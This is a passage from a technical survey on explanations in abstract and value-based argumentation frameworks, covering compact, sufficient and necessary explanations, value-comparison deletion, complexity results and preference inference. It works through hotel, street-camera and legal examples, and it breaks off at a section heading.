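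An explanation is *compact* if it contains no smaller explanation. {A, E}, the explanation that neither hotel is cheap, is compact. So is {A, D, F}, the explanation that the John Howard is noisy and the Ritz is full. {A, D, E} is not compact, because it is still an explanation without D. An explanation is *verbose* if no larger explanation contains it. The verbose explanation here is {A, D, E, F}, which includes every reason. In their 2015 paper, Fan and Toni also define *minimal* explanations, which have the fewest members. Only {A, E} is minimal here.

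To compute these sets, they collect all admissible dispute trees for A into a *dispute forest*. The four trees for the hotel example are as follows.

| Answer to B | Answer to C | Proponent's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | A, D, E |
| D | F | A, D, F |
| E | E | A, E |
| E | F | A, E, F |

The proponent's arguments in each tree form an explanation, and every explanation contains the proponent's arguments from at least one tree. Discarding every row that contains all of another row's arguments and at least one more leaves the compact explanations, {A, D, F} and {A, E}.

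Verbose explanations come from merging trees. Two trees can merge if no argument is on the proponent's side in one and on the opponent's side in the other. All four hotel trees can merge, which gives {A, D, E, F}. Sometimes no single explanation can include every reason. For example, if an objection has three answers and two of them attack each other, there are two verbose explanations, each leaving out a different one of those two answers.

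Building the whole forest takes a lot of computation, since ten objections with two answers each already produce 1,024 trees. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency* gives a polynomial-time algorithm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) suggests using it for this purpose, and uses related admissible sets to explain the behaviour of a learning program that has norms to follow. But the algorithm takes the extensions as input, and there may be very many of them. A single objection with ten independent answers has 1,023 explanations, so no algorithm can list them all quickly as the number of answers grows.

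### Fewest arguments, no spare arguments or the shortest dispute

"Minimal" can mean several things. In the hotel example, {A, D, F} contains no unnecessary arguments, but a smaller explanation exists. All four dispute trees have five nodes, so the length of the dispute doesn't distinguish them, even though two contain an argument the proponent didn't need.

The length of the dispute also matters in a slightly larger case. Suppose any of three hotels could have been chosen instead of the residence. One answer to all three is that they are over budget. Someone replies that the budget has gone up, and the answer to that is that the finance office refused the increase. The alternative is to answer each hotel separately with a fault that nobody disputes: one is full, another is closed for repairs and the third is too far away.

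The budget explanation has three arguments: the choice itself, the budget and the refusal. The explanation from separate faults, which goes through the hotels one by one, has four. Neither contains an unnecessary argument. The tree for the budget explanation has 13 nodes, because the dispute over the increase is repeated under each hotel, while the tree for the separate faults has only 7. Which explanation is better therefore depends on whether the aim is to use the fewest arguments or to have the shortest dispute.

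The amount of computation needed also differs. Finding the fewest answers that together meet every objection is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard even if nothing attacks the answers. This means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Finding the shortest dispute is no easier in general, as Caminada's result on discussion length suggested.

Starting from an accepted set makes it much easier to find one without spare arguments. The procedure removes one argument, then every argument that now lacks a defence. If A is still there, it keeps the smaller set. Otherwise, it restores the arguments it just removed. After it has tried each argument once, it can remove nothing more. The result depends on the order in which it tries them. In the hotel example, trying D first leads to {A, E}, and trying E first leads to {A, D, F}.

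For most purposes, the version that is easier to compute is good enough if someone checks the result. According to social science research cited by Borg and Bex, people usually prefer simpler explanations, but this leaves open whether three arguments with a digression are simpler than four without one.

### Arguments that suffice and arguments that are necessary

Readers of a short explanation may think the outcome depended on the arguments it cites. Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, distinguish sufficiency from necessity. A set of arguments is *sufficient* for an argument K if it is conflict-free, contains only arguments that bear on K through attack or defence, and defends K against all attackers. An argument is *necessary* for K if it bears on K and no admissible set contains K without it.

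In the 2024 version of their example, with the letters changed, L attacks K, and M and N both attack L. M and M′ attack each other, as do N and N′. {M} is sufficient for K because M attacks L and defends itself against M′. {N} is sufficient for the same reason. Neither M nor N is necessary, since {K, M, N′} and {K, M′, N} are both admissible.

The 2020 version contains a slip. N does not attack N′ there, so a further argument has to. Borg and Bex still give {N} as sufficient. They prove that every sufficient set is admissible, but {N} is not admissible because it does not counter the attack from N′. The sufficient set should include the further argument.

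In the hotel example, {E} and {D, F} are each sufficient, and no argument is necessary. An argument is necessary only if every explanation includes it, so a choice with many good reasons may have no necessary arguments. If the hotels cut their prices, the decision would stay the same, because the John Howard would still be noisy and the Ritz would still be full. Someone who reads only the compact explanation {A, E} could think the decision would change.

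Finding a sufficient set with the fewest members is as hard as finding the smallest explanation. Testing whether an argument is necessary is easy if there is only one preferred extension. One leaves the argument out, removes whatever is now undefended and checks whether K remains. If there are several preferred extensions, one has to repeat the test for each extension that contains K.

Lawyers often ask whether something would have happened "but for" a particular factor. That test fails when K has two independent defences, M and N. K would survive the loss of either one, so neither passes the test, even though K would fall without both. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) approaches counterfactual explanations in abstract argumentation through *actual causality*, the study of what caused a particular outcome, where such backup causes are a standard problem. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2025),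 in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, extend sufficient, necessary and counterfactual explanations to frameworks in which arguments have numerical strengths. The paper uses these to explain why two arguments have swapped places in the order of strength after an update to the framework.

A sufficient set defends an argument against the other arguments in the given framework. *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Ulbricht and Wallner, 2021) covers the case where some of those arguments are missing. It defines a *strong explanation* of an argument as a set S such that the argument is acceptable in every framework made up of S and any selection of the other arguments.

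They illustrate it with a debate in 2020 about holding a conference online.

- *Online*: an online conference avoids a superspreader event.
- *In person*: an online conference is not the same as meeting in person. This attacks *online*.
- *Not this year*: that would be a good point in any year but 2020. This attacks *in person*.
- *Flying*: all this flying destroys the environment. This attacks both *in person* and *not this year*.
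- *Small community*: the field is too small to affect the climate. This attacks *flying*.

The only admissible set containing *online* also contains *not this year* and *small community*. But *online* and *not this year* are enough for a strong explanation, because the conference goes online whichever other arguments are raised. If nobody mentions flying, *not this year* defeats *in person*. If somebody mentions flying and nobody replies, *flying* defeats both *not this year* and *in person*. If *small community* is raised too, it defeats *flying*, so *not this year* again defeats *in person*.

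Strong explanations can therefore be smaller than admissible sets, and they would suit Carla if she did not know which arguments the judge was going to hear. But a minimal strong explanation may contain arguments that attack each other, because one matters for some selections and the other for different ones, so it may not be a position that anyone could hold. It is also harder to compute. With 20 arguments outside the set, there are over a million selections to consider. Ulbricht and Wallner prove that the problems are higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP, than the corresponding problems for extensions. Their *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* extends the idea to arguments with an internal structure.

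### Answering only what somebody asked

Another way to shorten an explanation is to find out what the listener wants to know. People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?". Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call P the *fact* and Q the *foil*. Their explanation keeps only the arguments that both defend the fact and count against the foil without being answered.

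An example adapted from software that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops has two arguments defending the conclusion that a shop is fraudulent. The first is that the complaint against the shop cannot be retracted, because the police know the owner. The second is that the chamber of commerce no longer lists the shop's address, because the registration recently lapsed. A shop owner who asks why the police did not treat his registration as an exemption needs to hear only about the registration. If he doesn't name a foil, candidates can be found among the arguments that conflict with the conclusion, which are identified by the attacks in the framework. The method involves no minimisation, and once the extensions are known, it takes little more computation than the two explanations it compares.

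The listener can also narrow the explanation by objecting. In *Explainable and Argumentation-based Decision Making with Qualitative Preferences for Diagnostics and Prognostics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) describe *explaining dialogues* for a system that uses similar past patients to predict whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease. They start with an admissible dispute tree and cut off the branches that the user has not asked about. The remaining *partial dispute tree* becomes a conversation. Each objection adds its assumptions to a list, each reply removes the assumptions of the objection it answers, and the dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end.

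A successful dialogue proves that the partial tree is admissible, but only in a framework made up of the arguments the two sides mentioned. On its own, this is weak evidence, since the user may not have thought of the best objection. The full tree makes up for this because it already contains a reply to every objection. Building the full tree takes most of the computation, and cutting branches off it doesn't require a search for the smallest set.

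Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, define a *lean explanation*, which leaves out the dispute and lists the goals that a decision meets and, where necessary, the rival decisions that fail to meet them. If the John Howard is near and clean while the student residence is cheap and clean, the lean explanation for the John Howard is that it is clean and, unlike the residence, near. Finding a lean explanation takes little more than a table of decisions and goals, and the list does not have to be as short as possible.

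When goals differ in importance, a lean explanation can omit the comparison that decided the outcome. In one example, an option meets goals 2, 4 and 5, and its rival meets goals 2 and 3. The decision maker prefers goal 3 to either 4 or 5 alone, but prefers 4 and 5 together to goal 3. The lean explanation lists goal 2, goals 4 and 5, and the name of the rival. It includes neither goal 3 nor the preference, although the preference determines whether goals 4 and 5 can appear. Fan and Toni mention the preference when they put the example into words, so they evidently regard it as part of the reason.

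### What happens on a defeat graph

All the methods that select arguments from an attack graph also work on a defeat graph, with "defeats" in place of "attacks". They need less computation when the values are completely ranked, because there is then normally only one accepted set, which is quick to find. For A in Hal's case, the methods give the following results.

| | Life first, four arguments | Property first, six arguments |
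|---|---|---|
| Accepted set | A, B, D | A, C, E |
| Compact, minimal and verbose explanation | A | A, C |
| Smallest sufficient set | none needed | C |
| Necessary arguments | none | C |
| Minimal strong explanation | A | A, C |

Every entry is correct, and the explanations no longer include B and E. But like the plain trees, the entries omit values and failed attacks.

Requiring arguments to be relevant doesn't help. For Borg and Bex, an argument is relevant to A if it attacks or defends A, directly or through other arguments. In the attack graph, D is relevant because it attacks C, which defends A. In the defeat graph when property is ranked first, D's attack on C is missing, so D is irrelevant under this definition.

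A contrastive question shows the gap more clearly. A and D both appeal to the value of life, so Hal might ask why the judge who ranks property first accepts A rather than D. The judge accepts A because C defends it and rejects D because E defeats it. These two explanations share no argument, so the contrastive explanation is empty. Borg and Bex show that this is rare. Yet both results depend on property ranking above life. If life ranked first in the six-argument version, the judge would reject A and accept D.

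*Choices and their consequences* (2021) explains an extension by the choices that produced it. In the Nixon diamond, someone has to choose between the Quaker argument and the Republican one. In general, such choices arise on cycles with an even number of arguments, and everything else follows mechanically. But a complete ranking of the values normally leaves no cycles in the defeat graph, so here too the audience has already made every choice by ranking the values, and there are none left to list.

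### Whether minimality is at fault

Even the verbose explanations in the table above, which are as large as an explanation can be, contain no values and no failed attacks. This information is therefore missing before the explanations are minimised, although minimising would also remove any failed attack, since the defence never needs one.

Zeng and colleagues' system includes the priorities between goals in the framework as assumptions, which other arguments can attack. In their example, the system selects past patient 1097 as the closest match for patient 675. The user objects that patient 98, unlike 1097, had the same initial diagnosis as 675. The system responds that 1097 and 675 have similar variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's, and that the gene matters more than the initial diagnosis. When the user disputes this priority, the system responds that the priority applies to women and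 that patient 675 is a woman. This short dialogue includes both the comparison that decided the case and a defence of it.

We can do the same for Hal. With life ranked first, we add an argument R, that life ranks above property, and split Carla's objection into B, that it is wrong to infringe property rights, and B\*, that this wrong outweighs Hal's need. B\* attacks A, and R attacks B\*, so the judge can still accept B. C could also defend A against B\*, but D defeats C, so the only compact explanation of A is {A, R}. With property ranked first, we split D in the same way and add R′, that property ranks above life. The compact explanation becomes {A, C, R′}. The selection method is the same as before, but the explanations now include the ranking.

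Most of the problem therefore comes from using the defeat graph as an input. Minimality contributes too, because on a defeat graph it counts arguments but not value comparisons. Suppose A faces two objections. One reply, X, answers both, but X has an attacker that fails only because property ranks above life. Two other replies, P and Q, answer one objection each. Nothing attacks P or Q, and each has the same value as the objection it answers. The smallest explanation is {A, X}. It would not convince anyone who ranks life above property, whereas {A, P, Q} holds under every ranking. If the comparison counts as an item, R′, then {A, X, R′} and {A, P, Q} both have three members, and the explainer has a reason to ask which of them the listener will accept. One can also minimise the comparisons, which is a different search.

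Even {A, C, R′} leaves out D, the argument that no one should die of poverty, because set explanations contain only the proponent's arguments, whatever the input and whether or not the set is minimal. For the same reason, {A, E} in the hotel example doesn't include either hotel as an objection. Carla has to see the tree to find out what the comparison was needed for.

The two forms work well together if we first choose a compact set and then draw the annotated tree using only arguments from that set as replies. Failed attacks then appear only where they bear on the chosen defence. If twenty attacks on C all fail because property ranks above life, the tree can show that comparison once and list the attacks beside it.

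## Finding which value comparisons decided the outcome

An annotated tree gives the value comparison behind each attack it shows, but the outcome may not depend on every comparison. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to keep a camera on a street, and there are three arguments, each with its own value.

- **x** (safety): Keep the street camera.
- **y** (privacy): It films private gardens.
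- **w** (cost): Removing it loses the insurance discount.

y attacks x, and w attacks y. Three values have six complete rankings.

| Ranking, highest first | y's attack on x | w's attack on y | Accepted set | Plain tree defending x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety, privacy, cost | fails | fails | x, y, w | x |
| safety, cost, privacy | fails | succeeds | x, w | x |
| cost, safety, privacy | fails | succeeds | x, w | x |
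| cost, privacy, safety | succeeds | succeeds | x, w | x, y, w |
| privacy, safety, cost | succeeds | fails | y, w | none |
| privacy, cost, safety | succeeds | fails | y, w | none |

The camera stays under four of the six rankings and is removed only if privacy ranks first. Three of those four rankings produce the same plain tree, with x as its only node, so a resident who sees the tree can't tell which of the three the council used.

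The annotated tree is also the same for all three. In it, y sits below x, with a note that the attack fails because safety ranks above privacy. The note is correct, but a reader could infer from it that the camera would be removed if the council ranked privacy above safety. That inference is wrong for a council that ranks cost first, safety second and privacy last. If safety and privacy swap places, y's attack succeeds, but w defeats y and the camera stays.

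### Comparisons that are enough on their own

A set of value comparisons is *sufficient* for an argument if the argument is accepted under every complete ranking consistent with the set. "Safety above privacy" is sufficient for x because the camera stays under all three rankings consistent with it. "Cost above privacy" is also sufficient. "Safety above cost" is not, because it is consistent with the ranking privacy, safety, cost, under which the camera is removed.

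Bench-Capon and colleagues call an argument *objectively acceptable with respect to* an audience R, which may be partial, if it is accepted under every complete ranking compatible with R. A set of comparisons is therefore sufficient for x exactly when x is objectively acceptable with respect to that set. If R contains no comparisons, the definition reduces to ordinary objective acceptability.

A complete ranking is always sufficient for the arguments accepted under it, but it usually contains far more comparisons than are needed to determine the outcome. A ranking of ten values contains 45 comparisons, and an explanation should keep only those that are needed.

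### Deleting comparisons one at a time

Bench-Capon and colleagues give no procedure for this, but one follows from their definitions.

1. List all the comparisons in the audience's ranking, including those that follow from others.
2. Remove one comparison from the list.
3. Test whether the argument is accepted under every complete ranking that agrees with the comparisons still on the list.
4. If it isn't, put the comparison back.
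5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every comparison has had one turn.

For a council that ranks safety first, cost second and privacy third, the list of comparisons is "safety above cost", "cost above privacy" and "safety above privacy". Without "safety above cost", two rankings fit the list, and the camera stays under both, so that comparison can be dropped. Without "cost above privacy" as well, three rankings fit, and the camera stays under all of them, so that comparison can be dropped too. Removing "safety above privacy" would empty the list, so all six rankings would fit, and the camera would be removed under two of them. That comparison therefore has to stay, and it is the only one in the result.

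If "safety above privacy" comes up before "cost above privacy", the result is "cost above privacy" instead. Whichever comes up first is dropped, because the other still protects x.

Either result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. One pass of the procedure always produces a subset-minimal result. The procedure puts a comparison back only when it finds a ranking that agrees with the rest of the list and rejects the argument. Later steps only shorten the list, so the same ranking still agrees with the other comparisons left at the end, and the restored comparison is still needed.

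The rejecting ranking is worth including in the explanation. In the camera example, it can be privacy, safety, cost. A resident can quickly check that the camera is removed under this ranking, and so see why the explanation has to include the comparison.

Step 1 includes implied comparisons because, with only the neighbouring pairs "safety above cost" and "cost above privacy", the procedure would always return "cost above privacy" and never find the other answer. But the list can omit any pair of values that no attack connects. For example, no argument about safety attacks one about cost, or the reverse, so the order of those two values has no direct effect on any attack. Omitting such pairs saves tests and keeps irrelevant comparisons out of the explanation.

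A subset-minimal result isn't always the shortest one. Suppose we add a second objection based on privacy, that the council keeps the recordings for a year, and an answer based on legality, that the camera's licence requires this. "Safety above privacy" alone still protects x from both objections. Without it, x needs both "cost above privacy" and "legality above privacy". A council that ranks privacy last could get either explanation, depending on the order of deletion.

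### When either comparison would have been enough

The council that ranks safety first, cost second and privacy third keeps the camera. It ranks both safety and cost above privacy, but neither comparison is necessary for that outcome. The camera would stay if the council moved privacy above cost but left safety on top, and it would also stay if the council put cost first and privacy above safety. A lawyer's "but for" test would therefore count neither comparison as a cause, just as it would count neither of two independent defences. The test can't fully explain the outcome, because the camera goes if the council puts privacy first.

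One could say that "safety above privacy" decided the outcome, because it made y's attack fail and x then needed no further defence. The annotated tree gives this answer, which explains well what happened to the residents' objection. But it is a poor guide to what would change the result, and it would be the same for a council that cares most about cost.

A more complete answer is that the camera stayed because privacy did not come first, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. This follows from the two subset-minimal sets, since privacy comes first exactly when neither "safety above privacy" nor "cost above privacy" holds. In general, an argument is accepted under a complete ranking if and only if the ranking contains at least one of the argument's subset-minimal sufficient sets. The full list of these sets therefore gives the exact condition for acceptance, and a ranking reverses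 the result only if it violates at least one comparison in every set.

The list of subset-minimal sets can be long. If ten objections can each be dealt with by either of two comparisons, and all the comparisons are independent, there are 1,024 such sets. Listing the two comparisons beside each objection would then be better than writing out every combination.

An explainer could also choose the comparison that the listener already accepts. A resident who ranks cost first and privacy above safety won't be persuaded by "safety above privacy", but "cost above privacy" should persuade her. Bench-Capon's models are about persuasion, so this is a legitimate use of them. But the council would mislead her if it presented "cost above privacy" as its only reason. She might then persuade the insurer to keep the discount without the camera, which removes w, and then find that the camera stays because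 of safety. The council would be more honest if it told her that either comparison was enough and that it holds both.

The other two winning rankings are simpler because each depends on a single comparison. If a council ranks safety first, privacy second and cost third, x wins only because safety ranks above privacy, and reversing that comparison takes the camera down. If it ranks cost first, privacy second and safety third, x wins only because cost ranks above privacy. In the two losing rankings, x loses because privacy ranks above both safety and cost, and both comparisons are necessary.

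### Dropping a comparison does not mean leaving the values unranked

Step 3 of the deletion procedure tests every ranking that agrees with the remaining comparisons. Removing the comparison from the audience and working out the accepted arguments once would be faster, but it would not be an equivalent test, because attacks between two unranked values succeed in both directions.

In the four-argument version of Hal's case, A wins under both complete rankings, so the correct set of sufficient comparisons is empty. But A loses if the values are unranked, so the shortcut would restore the comparison. It would then report each judge's ranking of life and property as necessary for A to win, even though the two judges rank them in opposite orders.

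In the camera example, the shortcut makes the opposite error. If the council compares no values, w defeats y and x is accepted. When the council ranks safety first, then cost, then privacy, the shortcut deletes all three comparisons, which implies that the values made no difference, even though x loses whenever privacy comes first.

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that neither acceptance without a value ranking nor acceptance under every ranking implies the other. In one of their examples, an argument is accepted under every ranking, although no argument is accepted without one. In another, an argument belongs to the only preferred extension when there is no ranking but is not accepted under one of the two rankings. In a third, an argument is accepted without a ranking but indefensible with one, because it has two attackers and each ranking makes the counterattack on one of them fail.

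For the same reason, an explanation based on sufficient comparisons should mention that it assumes a complete ranking.

### How much computation the test needs

Finding the accepted set for one complete ranking is quick. The difficulty is that k values have k! possible rankings, which is 6 for three values, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Fixing some comparisons reduces the number, but fixing only one still leaves half of all rankings to check.

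Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking of values is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is accepted under every ranking is coNP-complete, even if no comparisons are fixed in advance. A fast method that works in every case is therefore unlikely to exist. A ranking under which the argument is accepted is a short, easily checked proof that at least one such ranking exists. Similarly, a ranking under which it is rejected is a short proof that it is not accepted under every ranking. Nobody knows of a proof that is always short for showing that an argument is accepted under no ranking, or under every ranking.

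For each comparison that the deletion procedure restored, it found a ranking under which the argument is rejected without that comparison, so a reader can check that the comparison is needed. Checking that the whole set is sufficient is harder, because the reader may have to go through every ranking that agrees with the set.

Checking rankings in groups often saves a great deal of work. In the camera example, three checks cover all six rankings, one for each value that can come first. If safety is first, y's attack fails whatever the order of the other two values. If cost is first, w defeats y, and if privacy is first, y defeats x.

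Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson turn this idea into an algorithm in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation*. The algorithm ranks one value highest, removes from the dispute tree all attacks on arguments with that value by arguments with other values, and works out the status of the root. It ranks further values only if the status is still undecided. In one example with four values, it finds an argument indefensible after 6 checks, instead of the 24 needed to go through every ranking.

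Nofal and colleagues compared their algorithm with the exhaustive method on 9,844 random frameworks. For frameworks with nine values, the new algorithm needed an average of 5.92 checks and took about a tenth of a second. The exhaustive method checked all 362,880 rankings and took about 46 seconds. (The printed table swaps the exhaustive method's two columns, so the factorials appear under the heading for time.) In a separate experiment with 30 arguments and 15 values, the new algorithm averaged about 83 checks. Nofal and colleagues suspect that the average still grows exponentially, and the worst case is no better than for the exhaustive method.

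These averages may be too optimistic for the deletion procedure. The algorithm can stop as soon as two rankings disagree, which shows that the argument is subjectively acceptable. To delete a comparison, the procedure has to establish that no remaining ranking rejects the argument, so it can't stop early. But most disputes have few values, and Bench-Capon expects two to be enough for many of them. Even with five values, checking all 120 rankings for each of the ten comparisons takes at most 1,200 quick runs.

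### Chains and parity

Bench-Capon divides attackers into chains to find an argument's status without trying any rankings. This works if no argument has more than one attacker. An *argument chain* is a sequence of arguments with the same value. No argument in the chain attacks the first one, and each later argument is attacked only by the one before it. Because the values are equal, every attack in the chain succeeds under any ranking. If the first argument stands, the second falls, the third stands, and so on. If the first falls, these results are reversed.

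One finds the status of an argument by working back through its attackers, starting a new chain whenever the value changes and stopping when an earlier value returns. Bench-Capon calls this series of chains a *line of argument*. His theorem assumes that no cycle of attacks has only one value.

- The argument is objectively acceptable if it has an odd number in its own chain and every chain behind it has an even number of arguments.
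- It is indefensible if it has an even number in its own chain and every chain behind it has an even number of arguments.
- It is subjectively acceptable if any chain behind it has an odd number of arguments.

The length of a chain matters because only its last argument attacks the next chain. In a chain of odd length, the last argument is accepted whenever the first is. If an audience ranks this chain's value highest, the last argument therefore defeats the first argument of the next chain and reverses whether each argument there is accepted. In a chain of even length, the last argument is rejected if the first is accepted, so it does not affect the next chain.

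In the four-argument version of Hal's case, A is alone in its chain. The chain behind it consists of the two arguments from property, C and then B. D comes next, but its value is life again, so the search stops. A's own chain has an odd number of arguments and the only chain behind it has an even number, so A is objectively acceptable. The chain behind C contains only D, so C is subjectively acceptable.

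In the camera example, x is subjectively acceptable because it is in a chain of one, and so is y behind it. The theorem gives this answer without using w, and x would have the same status if w didn't exist. But w affects which comparisons are sufficient, since without it only "safety above privacy" would protect x. The theorem can therefore show that an argument doesn't depend on the ranking, but if the argument does depend on it, the theorem doesn't identify which comparisons matter.

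Allowing only one attacker per argument is also a serious restriction. In the six-argument version of Hal's case, A would be objectively acceptable if B's line were the only one, but F also attacks A, and A is accepted only if property ranks first.

Combining the results for separate lines doesn't work either. Suppose an argument faces two objections, one that loses only if privacy ranks above safety and another that loses only if safety ranks above privacy. The argument is subjectively acceptable on each line by itself but indefensible against both together, because no ranking defeats both objections. Bench-Capon warns that a ranking that defeats one threat may also defeat an argument needed against another, which is why the general problem can require so many rankings.

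### Cases that are easy to compute

Some frameworks with several attackers per argument are still easy. Nofal and colleagues show that if no attack connects two arguments with the same value, every argument without attackers is objectively acceptable and every other argument is subjectively acceptable. An audience can accept an attacked argument by ranking that argument's value first, or reject it by ranking an attacker's value first. The camera example is one of these frameworks.

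Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, study how many arguments can share a value before problems become hard. Paul Dunne, a co-author of the 2007 paper on audiences, had shown that three are enough, even if the attacks form a tree. He conjectured that the problem would be easy with at most two arguments per value. Kim and colleagues prove that deciding whether some ranking accepts an argument remains NP-hard under this limit, even if only one attack in the framework connects arguments with the same value.

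For frameworks with at most two arguments per value, a *certifying path* shows how an argument can be accepted by raising the ranking step by step. In an example about city planning, arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. To accept a, the path has to deal with b, which attacks a and has the same value, so no ranking can stop the attack. Only d attacks b, and for that attack to succeed, economics has to rank above sustainability. But c, which has the same value as d, attacks d, and only f attacks c, so traffic has to rank above economics. Nothing attacks f, so the path is complete.

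This path gives the reason for each comparison, and both are necessary here because argument a is accepted only under the ranking traffic, economics, sustainability. In larger frameworks, the ranking that Kim and colleagues build from a certifying path also puts all the unused values at the bottom. The deletion procedure can remove any unnecessary comparisons this adds.

The hardness proof uses the same paths. It turns a logical formula into a framework in which a path must include one literal from each clause and cannot include two that contradict each other. Finding such a path is then equivalent to finding a way to make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

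The problem is easy for frameworks with at most two arguments per value if the arguments divide into two groups and attacks occur only between the groups. It is also easy, with any number of arguments per value, if the graph remains close enough to a tree after linking every two arguments that share a value. Kim and colleagues give a linear-time bound for this case, but they derive it from a general theorem in logic that does not directly provide a practical program.

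There is also a simple test for acceptance under every ranking when at most two arguments share a value. Kim and colleagues prove that x passes if none of its attackers shares its value and none would be accepted under any ranking once all arguments with x's value are removed. For Hal's argument A, removing the arguments whose value is life leaves C attacking B. Both have property as their value, so B always loses and A passes. For the camera, removing x leaves w attacking y, and y wins if privacy ranks above cost, so x fails. The test also shows that ranking privacy above both cost and safety defeats x.

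### From an accepted set back to a ranking

Sometimes an audience discloses which arguments it accepts but not how it ranks the values. Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm, FIND AUDIENCE, that takes a set of arguments and looks for a ranking under which an audience would accept exactly that set. Their paper also describes a dialogue in which the players build a ranking as they need it.

1. Start with no comparisons.
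2. For every attack between two members of the set, rank the target's value above the attacker's. Report failure if the two values are the same.
3. Add all the comparisons that follow from these, and report failure if they contradict each other.
4. For each argument outside the set whose value also belongs to a member, look for a member that attacks it and whose value does not already rank below the argument's value. Report failure if there is none.
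5. For each other argument outside the set, choose a member that attacks it and rank that member's value above the argument's. Report failure if there is none.
6. Add all the comparisons that follow, and return the result.

If the council accepts x, y and w, the attacks among them require safety above privacy and privacy above cost, which gives the whole ranking. If the council accepts only x and w, the algorithm returns "cost above privacy", because w must defeat y. If the council accepts y and w, the algorithm returns privacy above both cost and safety.

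The accepted set therefore rules out rankings that the plain tree leaves open. A one-node tree leaves three rankings, but if the council also accepts y, only one remains. If it rejects y, two remain, and they differ only in the order of safety and cost, which doesn't affect any attack.

However, FIND AUDIENCE explains the whole accepted set, which can take more comparisons than explaining one argument. When the council accepts x, y and w, the algorithm returns "privacy above cost" and "safety above privacy", although explaining why the camera is accepted takes only the second. When the council accepts x and w, the algorithm returns "cost above privacy", although a council that ranks safety first could equally have relied on "safety above privacy".

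The running time grows only with the square of the number of arguments, even though the question about a single argument is NP-complete, because the input already specifies the status of every other argument. For the same reason, a failure doesn't show that any particular member of the set is unacceptable. If the council named x alone, the algorithm would fail because nothing in the set attacks w.

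As printed, the algorithm contains an error in step 4. A counterexample has three arguments, x and z with value v1 and y with value v2, and the only attack is by y on z. The target set is {x, y}. It contains no internal attacks, so the algorithm has collected no comparisons by the end of step 3. Step 4 applies because z has the same value as x, but it adds nothing because y attacks z and no comparison so far ranks v1 above v2. The algorithm therefore returns an empty set of comparisons, which is supposed to mean that every complete ranking accepts exactly x and y. But if v1 ranks first, y's attack fails and z is accepted too.

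The correct answer is "v2 above v1". Step 4 treats an attack as successful when the two arguments' values are not ranked against each other, while the theorem about the algorithm covers every possible ranking of those values. The shortcut for the deletion procedure confuses the same two things.

Adding the missing comparison in step 4 fixes this example, but a careless choice among several attackers could lead to a contradiction that another choice would have avoided. It is safer to build the ranking from the top. A value can take the next place if

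- all the values that step 2 requires above it already have places, and
- every argument outside the set with this value has an attacker in the set whose value is either the same or already in place.

If values remain but none qualifies, no complete ranking works. Placing one value never disqualifies another, so any qualifying value can go next. In the example, v1 can't go first because z's attacker has the value v2. v2 has no such restriction, so the ranking is v2, then v1. The deletion procedure can then shorten this ranking, testing each time whether the accepted set stays the same.

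### Inferring preferences between arguments

Other methods infer preferences between individual arguments instead of values. *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (Mahesar, Oren and Vasconcelos, 2024) starts from an accepted set of arguments and lists the possible preferences.

- An outsider attacks a member, and no other member defends it. The member must be preferred to the outsider.
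- A member attacks an outsider that doesn't attack it back. The member must be preferred or equal to the outsider.
- An outsider attacks a member, and another member defends it. Any preference between the outsider and the attacked member is possible.

For the set {x, w} in the camera example, w must be preferred or equal to y, while x may be preferred to y, equal to it or less preferred, which gives six combinations. In a complete ranking, cost and privacy can't be equal, so cost must rank above privacy, while safety may rank above or below privacy. The list is long, but unlike FIND AUDIENCE, it shows that any preference between x and y is acceptable as long as w defeats y.

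The number of combinations grows exponentially, so Mahesar and colleagues also offer an approximate method. In their main example, which has five arguments and five attacks, one accepted set has 12 combinations. The example follows the three situations above, but the printed algorithm counts a member as a defender only if nothing attacks it. On this example, the printed algorithm would force one of the preferences that the example leaves open and return 4 combinations instead of 12.

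Mahesar's *Computing Argument Preferences and Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* presents an earlier version that offers the preferences directly as explanations. If an argument survives an attack without a defender, the program reports a *direct* preference for it over its attacker. If another argument defends it, the program reports an *indirect* preference and names the defender. Naming the defender is useful, but calling this a preference can mislead. A council that ranks cost first, then privacy, then safety would be told that it indirectly prefers x to y because of w, although it ranks privacy above safety.

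All these methods have a more basic limitation for value-based frameworks. Mahesar and colleagues require that no member of the accepted set attacks another. This excludes {x, y, w} and both accepted sets in the four-argument version of Hal's case, {A, B, D} and {A, C, D}. Those sets contain failed attacks, which are the clearest evidence of how the audience ranks its values, so the method can't take the most informative inputs.

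Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, do not have this restriction. They start with a graph in which each argument is labelled accepted, rejected or undecided, and ask whether any order of preference between the arguments could produce those labels. They answer this for four ways of treating an attack on a preferred argument. If the attack disappears, as in Bench-Capon's framework, an algorithm can decide the question in polynomial time. It gives each argument a rank, raises the ranks that are too low, and reports failure if any rank exceeds the number of arguments.

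A positive answer shows that some preferences between the arguments would produce the labels, but there may be no ranking of the values that would. Suppose someone claims to accept all four arguments in Hal's case. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to D makes all three attacks fail, so Zaninotto and colleagues' test would allow the claim. But B and C are both arguments from property, so no ranking of life and property can make C's attack on B fail. FIND AUDIENCE reports failure as soon as it reaches that attack.

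## Dialogues in which a player states a value preference

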